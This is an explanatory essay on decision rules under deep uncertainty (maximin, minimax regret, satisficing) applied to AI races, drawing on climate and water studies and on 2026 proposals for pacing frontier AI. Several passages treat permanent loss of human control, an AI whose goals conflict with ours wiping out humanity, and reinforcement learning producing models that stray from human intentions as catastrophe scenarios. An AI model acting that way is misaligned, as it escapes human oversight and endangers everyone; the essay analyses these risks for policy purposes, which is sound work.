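Under satisficing, export controls win at a threshold of 25, verification research at 45 and joint limits at 85. A low threshold favors policies that avoid bad results, while a very high one favors policies with a chance at an excellent result, even if they do terribly in other kinds of race. Whoever sets the threshold therefore strongly influences the choice. Export controls win alone only at thresholds above 18 and up to 25. Verification research wins alone above 35 and up to 45, and again above 60 and up to 70. Joint limits win alone above 82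 and up to 90. At every other threshold, at least two policies tie.

Simon's strict version of satisficing is closely related to maximin, because the highest threshold that any policy can meet in every world is always the maximin score. At a threshold of 25, export controls are the only policy that is satisfactory in every world, and at 26 no policy is.

### Small changes that alter the choice

The best policy under minimax regret can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an official proposes giving the trailing state an ultimatum, a policy that would score 100 in Subversion and 0 in the other three worlds. The best score in Subversion rises from 75 to 100, so every original policy's regret there goes up by 25 points.

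| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 45 | 70 |
| Tight export controls | 45 | 45 |
| Verification research | 30 | 55 |
| Joint limits now | 65 | 90 |
| Ultimatum | not on the list | 90 |

Minimax regret now ranks export controls first, although the original policies' scores have not changed. The ultimatum comes joint last. The other three rules would still rank the original four policies as before, because they compare one policy's score with another's only in the final step.

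Critics have treated this as a serious fault since the 1950s because they think a bad option shouldn't affect the choice between two better ones. Savage answered that a compromise within a group may reasonably shift when a new option appears that some members like. An official who is convinced the world is Subversion does give up more by accepting verification research once the ultimatum is available. This defense is reasonable if the new option is real. But if adding an option can change the ranking, an official who wants export controls could get them by adding an extreme proposal, so the list of options needs as much scrutiny as the scores.

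Maximin has a different weakness, because a change that no policy caused and that helps all of them equally can reverse its ranking. Suppose a new safety technique raises every policy's score in Preemption by 20 points. The differences between policies stay the same, and so do all the regrets in the original table. But the worst score for verification research is now 38, in Preemption, while the worst for export controls is still 25, in Trust. Maximin therefore switches to verification research, and it even ranks doing nothing above export controls.

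The choice can also depend on one uncertain number. If export controls scored 45 in Trust instead of 25, their regret there would fall from 45 to 25. Their largest regret would then be 30, in Safe Harmony, the same as that of verification research. This tie holds for any Trust score of 40 or higher. At 45 the two policies also tie on the simple average, at 53.75, and on satisficing with a threshold of 45, where each passes in three worlds. They differ only on maximin, where export controls lead by 35 to 18, a wider margin than before. The case for verification research in this example therefore depends largely on how badly a rival that would otherwise have paused reacts to export controls.

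One way to break a tie on regret is to compare the second-largest regrets. This would favor verification research, at 17, over export controls, at 25. The convention is reasonable, but the original rule doesn't require it.

Governments can also combine policies. Suppose the leading state divides its effort equally between export controls and verification research, and gets the average of their scores in each world: 71, 47.5, 60 and 26.5. The mixture's worst score is 26.5, which beats the 25 of export controls alone. Its largest regret is 22.5, which beats the 30 of verification research alone. The single policies rank differently under maximin and minimax regret, but the mixture ranks above them under both. Real policies may not combine this neatly, so a combination needs its own row of scores. Export controls might damage the cooperation that verification needs, or the research might take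 little enough effort to do in full alongside them.

The rankings also differ partly because the rules use the scores differently. Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, from worst to best. Regret and averages involve subtracting or adding scores, which assumes that a loss from 75 to 45 is exactly as bad as a loss from 35 to 5. That assumption would be hard to defend for outcomes that range from a slower economy to a lost war.

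Mathematicians have tried to choose between such rules by listing the properties a good one should have. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND memorandum, examined various criteria in this way, treating the unknown world as the other player in a game. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) set out eight desirable properties and reported that none of the commonly used rules has them all. An "iterated" form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

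Maximin assumes the worst, which makes most sense against an opponent who gains whenever you lose. A rival in Safe Harmony or Trust also wants to avoid a disaster, and it has no reason to pick the world that hurts the other side most. This weakens the case for using maximin in an AI race, even though a rival state, unlike a flood, has motives and can respond to a policy.

### How often the rules agree in practice

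An invented table can make rules disagree as much as its inventor likes. In 2018 McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, tested how often they disagree about actual plans. They first showed that eleven different measures of robustness all follow the same three steps:

1. Convert the scores, for example into regrets or into passes and failures, or leave them as they are.
2. Select the worlds that will count, such as all of them or only the worst.
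3. Combine the selected values into one number, for example by averaging them. If only one world counts, there is nothing to combine.

| Rule | Step 1: convert | Step 2: select | Step 3: combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Leave unchanged | All worlds | Average |
| Maximin | Leave unchanged | Worst world | Nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | Regret | World with the largest regret | Nothing to combine |
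| Satisficing | Pass or fail | All worlds | Average, which gives the share passed |

These steps help show which judgment underlies a disagreement. McPhail and colleagues suggest pass-or-fail measures for hard requirements, such as a city's water supply meeting demand, and regret where people worry about paying for expensive projects they turn out not to need. They expect decision-makers to put more weight on extreme scenarios when a failure would be more severe. An AI race raises all these concerns at once, so the advice clarifies the choice of rule but doesn't determine which one to use.

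McPhail and colleagues then compared ten of the measures in three cases. The first had 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, tested in 125 scenarios. The second had 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, tested in 28 climate scenarios and scored separately for preventing floods and for supplying irrigation. The third had 11 plans for an imaginary river, the Waas, modeled on part of the Rhine delta. Those plans were tested in 3,000 scenarios and scored for flood damage and for casualties. For every two measures, they calculated the share of pairs of plans that both measures ranked in the same order.

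| Rules compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and simple average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and simple average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

In most of these comparisons, the choice of rule made little difference. Rules tend to agree when their calculations follow similar steps and when the plans' relative performance stays much the same from one scenario to the next. The third step of the calculation mattered most. One measure, based on how sharply a plan's results cluster instead of how good they are, agreed with maximin on only 8 percent of the pairs in Adelaide.

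Maximin did badly in Adelaide because many of the plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario. The rule treated these plans as equal, however much they differed in other scenarios. Maximin would be just as unhelpful in an AI race if the worst scenario ended in the same catastrophe under every policy.

The high percentages are only partly reassuring, because they measure agreement across all pairs of policies, while a government usually needs to know which policy comes first. In the invented table, maximin and the simple average rank four of the six pairs the same way but put different policies first. The test also left out satisficing, so it can't show how often a threshold would change the answer. The water scenarios differed mainly in climate, demand and land use, not in how a rival reacts, and a rival's reaction can make the better of two policies the worse one.

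### Regret across 100 climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, from July 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can change a large real-world decision. Its 100 model structures combine five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible, and five estimates of the damage from warming. Testing each structure's best policy in all 100 structures gives 10,000 results.

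The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80 percent of the candidate policies reach net zero later, and 30 percent only after 2100. Under the minimax regret policy, expected peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and structure. A policy designed to do best on average, with each structure weighted equally, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy.

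The rules rank the policies differently because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Most of the largest regrets come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Minimax regret favors fast cuts because of this imbalance, not because the rule is inherently cautious. In an AI race, it would favor whichever policy avoids the worse mistake. That mistake could be racing when a pause was possible or pausing while a rival raced.

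The study also tests choosing the policy with the smallest average regret. That policy also reaches zero emissions by 2050, and the study presents this as evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because with equal weights, ranking by average regret is the same as ranking by average score. A policy's average regret is the average of the best scores, which is the same for every policy, minus the policy's own average score. In the invented table, the average regrets are 13.75 for verification research, 18.75 for export controls, 26.25 for joint limits and 27.5 for doing nothing, and the policies rank in the same order by average score.

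The study's own formulas therefore imply that the slower, equal-weight policy should have the lowest average regret of all possible policies. It didn't win because it wasn't among the 100 candidates. Part of the gap of nearly thirty years may therefore come from the list of candidates rather than the rule, although the lopsided costs do push minimax regret toward faster cuts.

The list already includes the best policy for each structure, so adding another candidate shouldn't raise the regret of those already there, which was the problem with the ultimatum. A similar table for AI races would need the best available policy for each kind of race, and nobody has worked out what those policies are. The climate policies are also fixed in advance, so they can't be changed as people learn more.

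## What changes when the worst outcome is a catastrophe?

An AI race could make the economy richer or poorer, but it could also end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Anyone who scores policies for such a race has to put all these outcomes on one scale, where a catastrophe may outweigh everything else.

Suppose a policy brings benefits worth b and carries a probability q of a catastrophe that would cost L. Its expected score is b - q × L. If Policy A brings 10 more units of benefit than Policy B but its risk is 8 percentage points higher, B scores better when 0.08 × L exceeds 10, or when L is above 125. If L is 100,000, A's extra risk lowers its score by 8,000 units, while its extra benefits raise it by only 10. When L is large enough, comparing policies means comparing their probabilities of catastrophe, and benefits matter only if those probabilities are almost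 equal. The decision rules can still disagree about how to compare the probabilities.

### Two policies in two worlds

Imagine a government that can let its leading AI developer go ahead at once (Policy A) or hold it back for a year of safety testing (Policy B). In a controllable world, testing finds most of the dangerous faults. In a nearly hopeless world, nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so testing achieves little and the delay lets a more reckless rival catch up. The invented chances of catastrophe are as follows:

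| Policy | Controllable world | Nearly hopeless world | Highest risk | Largest avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go ahead | 10% | 50% | 50% | 8 points |
| B: test first | 2% | 52% | 52% | 2 points |

Maximin favors A, because its worst case is a 50 percent risk, compared with 52 percent for B. Minimax regret favors B, because choosing B adds at most 2 points of avoidable risk, while choosing A could add 8. The satisficing choice depends on the cap on risk. B meets a 5 percent cap in one world and A in neither, but A meets a 51 percent cap in both worlds and B in only one.

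B also has the lower average risk unless the probability of the nearly hopeless world is above 80 percent. A government that follows maximin therefore acts as if that probability were at least 80 percent, whether or not it has evidence for it. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the remaining danger is tolerable. B's largest regret is only 2 points, but B could still leave a 52 percent chance of catastrophe.

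According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), maximin and minimax regret give the same choice only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable result is the same in every world, because regret then differs from the score only by a constant. Here the best achievable risk is 2 percent in one world and 50 percent in the other. Maximin counts the 50 points of risk that no policy can remove, and minimax regret does not.

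### When every policy can end in extinction

The example treats the probability of catastrophe in each world as known. Strict maximin doesn't use probabilities and compares policies only by their worst outcomes. Extinction is possible under both policies, so maximin ranks them equally. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) describes an official looking for a pandemic policy that rules out the worst case. No policy does, so maximin offers no guidance, even though some policies would reduce the danger far more than others.

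One way to break the tie is to ignore the shared worst outcome and compare the second-worst ones, but this can give absurd results. If policy A's second-worst outcome is a recession and policy B's is a lost war, A ranks higher even if it makes extinction fifty times more likely.

A more sensible tie-break is to pick the policy with the lowest chance of extinction. But that requires the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid, and if they vary from world to world, the government faces the same choice as in the table above. It could at least discard a third policy with risks of 10 and 52 percent, which would tie with B on highest risk but never be safer. That doesn't help it choose between A and B, because each is safer in one world.

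### The dismal theorem

So far, L has been a fixed number. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers the case where nobody can put a firm limit on the loss. His "dismal theorem" is about fat-tailed risks, where extreme events are much more common than a bell curve implies. Stock prices are one example. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent, whereas the expected maximum under a bell curve with the same average and spread is about 16 percent.

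Weitzman's model compares the present with a time about two centuries from now. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, C, may be far lower because of climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and its value in a standard formula is C^(-η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption is a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it is a hundredth. The present value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is the average of C^(-η) over possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor.

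People have to estimate the probabilities in that average from limited evidence. In the simplest version, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. Allowing for the uncertainty about the width turns the bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. As disasters get larger on the logarithmic scale, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the average is infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that.

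A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a disaster of size s has probability proportional to 1/s³ and causes harm of 2^s. Probability times harm is then about 1 at size 10, 131 at size 20 and nearly 40,000 at size 30, so the least likely disasters add the most to the average harm.

Weitzman knows that actual losses are limited, so he assumes a minimum level of consumption. He ties it to the price people would put on reducing the risk that civilization ends. With η at 2, raising that price tenfold lowers the minimum from 1 percent of today's consumption to 0.1 percent. The assumption makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to set.

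Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the formula for the value of consumption makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance of an impact. He also shows that a fat tail produces the result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. The theorem contains no policies, and the very worst outcomes make no difference to the choice of policy if nothing can prevent them. This is also why the unavoidable 50 points in the example don't affect minimax regret.

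Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the critics into three groups. Some argue that an infinite value for the first extra unit doesn't mean people should sacrifice everything, because a large guaranteed reserve would keep future consumption well above zero. Millner answers that climate policy can't guarantee such a reserve. Others doubt that the tails are fat, since physics may limit how much the planet can warm by a given date. Millner replies that consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. The third group criticizes the formula. Millner thinks only this criticism holds up, but accepting it leaves open how a society should value a catastrophe.

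Some evidence comes from climate models. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three of them 100,000 times each and measured how quickly the probability of extreme costs falls as costs rise. It fell fast enough for the average cost to be finite in two models, but not in the third when the discount rate was low.

AI races have no comparable models or data, but the stable outcome of the game between two equal states described earlier also depends on the size of the loss. The theorem is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the expected loss from an AI race, but a weak argument for any particular policy. Racing and restraint could both have fat tails, and if both expected losses are infinite, comparing them can't show which policy is better. Weitzman raises the same problem in asking how to compare the tail risk of climate change with that of remedies such as geoengineering.

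### The case for preparing for the worst

Under precautionary principles, governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI as a precaution, partly because of the right to life. These principles don't specify how much governments should do or at what cost. Some philosophers and lawyers decide that using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

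The philosopher John Rawls, who relied on maximin in his theory of justice, gave three conditions that make it reasonable:

1. People have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care very little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The other choices could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Rawls treated maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions held fully. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build a "core precautionary principle" that applies only when they are met. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's illustration. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and Option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks wiser, because an extra $50 isn't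 worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. He argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. He says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The survey figures given earlier range from 38 to 51 percent of researchers, so his claim of a majority is doubtful, but even 38 percent is alarming.

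Tokson recommends maximin because the risk is so hard to quantify, but he also says experts can estimate it by multiplying the chances that someone builds a superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it wipes us out. If such estimates are good enough to act on, he doesn't need maximin. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify strict rules given a 10 percent chance of extinction, unless the rules created dangers of a similar size.

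### What precaution can cost

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy," though he lists conditions that make it attractive. His main concern is the benefits people give up by following it. In an example from his 2024 essay, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, although the possible loss is trivial compared with the possible gain. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice large gains in health, safety and wealth. Sunstein wants regulators to consider possible "miracles" as well as disasters.

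A society that always guards against the worst case could also run out of money. Sunstein imagines one that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters. Under maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes and might have nothing left for the lesser disasters, even those that are 90 percent likely.

Precautions can also create dangers. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that missile defenses might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation. In such cases, people can't use the rule "avoid the worst" to decide whether to go ahead.

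Phillips-Robins and Sunstein disagree about whether probabilities are ever truly missing. Phillips-Robins holds that every policy choice is a bet on some set of odds, so officials should state those odds and try to improve them. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labrador retrievers, but the dogs would still face real uncertainty. He has a point, since odds inferred from a choice may be a poor reason for making it. But Phillips-Robins is right that stated odds are easier to criticize than hidden ones.

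Sunstein's conclusion is fairly close to Gardiner's. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it requires giving up little. He also thinks strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be unwise.

### Competing worst cases in an AI race

In an AI race, even precaution might lead to catastrophe. A state that races could lose control of its AI, while a state that holds back could be dominated by a rival. Either choice could also lead to war. A trailing state might attack a racing leader before the leader wins, and a state that has paused might attack to stop a rival's project.

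Rawls's first and third conditions are plausible here, but the second is not. It requires the cautious choice to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a unilateral pause can't guarantee that because the rival could still lose control of its own AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that no competitor can slow down alone, so it calls for rules that bind all of them. A joint pause comes much closer to meeting the second condition, if both sides keep to it.

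Roussel and colleagues' model, which leaves out war, can give rough numbers for this choice. The figures below come from its formulas for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if a racing state wins and technological uncertainty of 0.1.

| State's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Chance that the rival wins safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | 15% | 42.5% |
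| Pause | Race | 12.3% | 69.5% |
| Pause | Pause | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the rival is either committed (it races whatever the other state does) or responsive (it copies the other state's choice). If only disaster counted, pausing would be better against both kinds of rival, and if only domination counted, racing would be. All the rules would favor the better choice in each case, so they can disagree only when both dangers count.

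Now suppose that, compared with a safe victory, domination does 10 units of harm and disaster does 40. The expected harm is then as follows:

| Policy | Committed rival | Responsive rival | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 5.25 |
| Pause | 11.85 | 5.00 | 11.85 | 1.60 |

Maximin, the rule people usually cite to argue for caution, favors a pause only once disaster is about ten times as bad as domination. Minimax regret favors one once disaster is about twice as bad. Between those thresholds, maximin favors racing, while minimax regret favors pausing because pausing against a committed rival is a smaller mistake than racing against one that would have stopped. Someone who regards extinction as incomparably worse than defeat would pause under either rule, and an official who considers foreign domination nearly as bad as extinction would race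 under both.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, a losing state gets nothing from a rival's safe victory. Assuming that it gets something would strengthen the case for pausing, while assuming a higher chance of war after a pause would weaken it.

### Who can rule a scenario out?

Any rule based on worst cases needs some limit on which cases count. Otherwise a far-fetched scenario could decide policy. Phillips-Robins recalls the suggestion that a particle accelerator might produce a "strangelet" that would collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. If any mention of extinction were enough to block a project, physicists could never have built a particle accelerator.

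Gardiner therefore counts only "realistic" threats. But deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough probability, which is what the advocates of maximin say they don't have. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in proposals to protect AI systems that might be sentient. These proposals call for precautions above a certain probability of sentience, but nobody can be confident whether a given system exceeds it.

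Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the larger a potential harm is, the less likely it should have to be before people take it seriously. He criticizes a *Nature* editorial for dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe when leading researchers in the field shared those fears. In his view, people who want to set such a risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

He also describes what can go wrong when people with a stake in the answer judge the risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

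AI companies have a similar interest in dismissing loss of control, and they may also gain from exaggerating the threat of a foreign victory. Price's principle applies to both dangers. If a small chance of losing control belongs on the list of scenarios, so does a small chance that a rival is secretly racing toward domination. A low bar for considering a scenario is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much weight the scenario should get. Under maximin or minimax regret, adding one scenario can change which policy is chosen, so the people who control the list have great power over the policy.

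Phillips-Robins proposes that US agencies publish annual reports with expert estimates of the probability and scale of catastrophic risks, including the uncertainties. Under non-binding principles accompanying the reports, agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. Phillips-Robins also wants officials to make a plausible case in words for any policy that rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. In an AI race, some of the evidence about rivals would be secret, so outsiders could check only part of such a report.

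## Who decides which outcomes are acceptable?

Satisficing counts the worlds where a policy meets a set standard. Its appeal is that people who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is might still agree on what they would refuse to accept. But somebody has to set the standards, and an AI race needs at least three: how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, how far ahead a rival may get, and how much growth a country will give up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, uses "human," "national" and "commercial" lenses that roughly match these three concerns.

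Suppose a government will accept at most a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a three-month lead for its rival and a loss of 2 percent of national income. The invented figures below show each policy's worst results across the kinds of race officials consider plausible.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Rival's lead | Lost income | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 15% | None | None | Catastrophe |
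| Safety tests and tight export controls | 8% | None | 1% | Catastrophe |
| Joint slowdown without inspections | 5% | 9 months | 2% | Rival's lead |
| Joint slowdown with inspections | 2% | 3 months | 4% | Lost income |

Every policy fails one standard, so none is acceptable. Tolerating an 8 percent risk would make the safety tests and export controls acceptable, tolerating a nine-month lead would do the same for the slowdown without inspections, and tolerating a 4 percent loss would do the same for the slowdown with inspections. If a different ministry is responsible for each standard, any of the three can block an agreement, and the final policy depends on which ministry relaxes its standard.

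The ministries' vetoes aren't equally strong, though. The race continues while they argue, which suits both the ministry that cares about the rival and the one that cares about income. Only the ministry that cares about catastrophe loses by waiting, so it is under the most pressure to compromise.

### Tolerable risk in other fields

Regulators in older industries have put numbers on the risks they will accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects aircraft makers to show that each kind of failure that could destroy a plane has a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. That number was based on past accident rates. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided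 the one-in-ten-million risk among them.

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face, or about one in two million a year. For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation multiplies the annual chance of failure by the number of people who would die, and sees a stronger case for repairs when the result is above 0.001. For a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people, that threshold is a one in a million chance of failure a year.

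Applying the dam guideline to all 8 billion people would allow an extinction risk of about one in eight trillion a year. No AI policy could be shown to meet that standard, not even a worldwide ban, because somebody might break it. The FAA's method doesn't transfer easily either, since it started from a record of accidents. A country that slows its AI companies may also leave the dangerous work to a less careful rival. Reactor safety rules don't have this problem, because making one country's reactors safer doesn't cause its neighbors to build worse ones.

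In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed modeling AI regulation on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models, and the government could block any that posed "unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. His outline sets no numerical limit on risk like the FAA's one in a billion, so officials would have to decide what is unacceptable model by model, under pressure from the company that wants to release it.

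### The Institute for Progress's five tests

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the US government "23 low-regret policy recommendations" on AI systems taking over the work of AI research in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). IFP wants officials to set thresholds in advance for when automated research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP hopes that thresholds can help opposing camps compromise, because people who think no company will ever reach them lose little by agreeing to them.

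Despite the label, the report doesn't calculate any regrets. It sets out five criteria for near-term policies, which work as pass-or-fail tests.

| Criterion | Situation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm | AI research could end in disaster | How likely the harm must be |
| Minimize any slowdown in the spread of existing AI | Growth matters as well as safety | How much slowdown is too much |
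| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | The danger was a false alarm | What happens if the danger is real and the policy is too weak |
| Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries | One competitor is more careful than another | Which one is more careful |
| Avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused | Officials or a few companies abuse new powers | Who judges the chance of misuse |

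Only the third criterion resembles regret, and it covers only the case where automated research turns out to be harmless. For example, preparing might lose 1 point in that case. If the research turns out to be dangerous, preparing might score 30 and binding limits 80. Preparing would then pass the third criterion easily but have a maximum regret of 50. IFP could answer that preparing makes binding limits possible later. That is a good answer if there is time to impose the limits after the danger becomes clear, but IFP itself expects that a sudden acceleration might come with little warning.

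The fourth criterion concerns rivalry most directly, and whether a policy meets it depends on which country is more cautious. Seven of the recommendations aim to extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks policy could, at best, extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would help a cautious United States slow down without falling behind. But if China is less eager to race, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the same controls put the more cautious country at a disadvantage and arguably fail the criterion.

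None of the five tests covers how a rival would react. In the Trust world, where each state pauses only if it expects the other to, a policy could pass all five and still convince the other state that a race is under way. The tests also don't cover what would happen if the United States fell behind, or if AI were already too far ahead of safety research for a slowdown to help much.

IFP leaves the danger threshold to be defined later. Its examples include an AI system that breaks a major encryption standard and a loss-of-control incident above some level of harm, but it calls these illustrations, not proposals. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines after taking public input. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to redirect companies' resources, yet the contributors it names are domestic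 and foreign AI companies, their suppliers and expert evaluators.

### Who proposed limits in 2026

The AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for US support in developing "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask for a particular limit. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed, and by early August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories.

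These employees have some credibility because they know the technology from the inside and were asking for tools that could restrain their own employers. But nobody elected them, so it was sensible to ask only for the option of slowing down and leave the decision to governments. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have gone further, calling on the labs to work together to pace frontier AI development. These lawmakers were elected, but only by voters in their own states.

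*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines national legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit could be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. These two thresholds could conflict, since a company that stopped might let an authoritarian state build AI first.

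Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits the same month. Under their two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

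Downes goes too far in dismissing this as a fancy way of having no limits, because a speed limit that a council can raise is still a speed limit. But it matters a great deal who can raise the limit on AI developers. If they judge their own safeguards, it will tend to rise whenever enough of them want it to.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's essay points to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Pachocki suggests that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a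 specific milestone.

Perplexity has the advantage of tracking results instead of inputs, so it can capture efficiency gains that a cap on chips would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of AI's recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

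Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he objected to relying on loss as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and gets feedback on the results. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples:

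| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Overall capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Limiting only pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that stray from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another concern Anthropic raised, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

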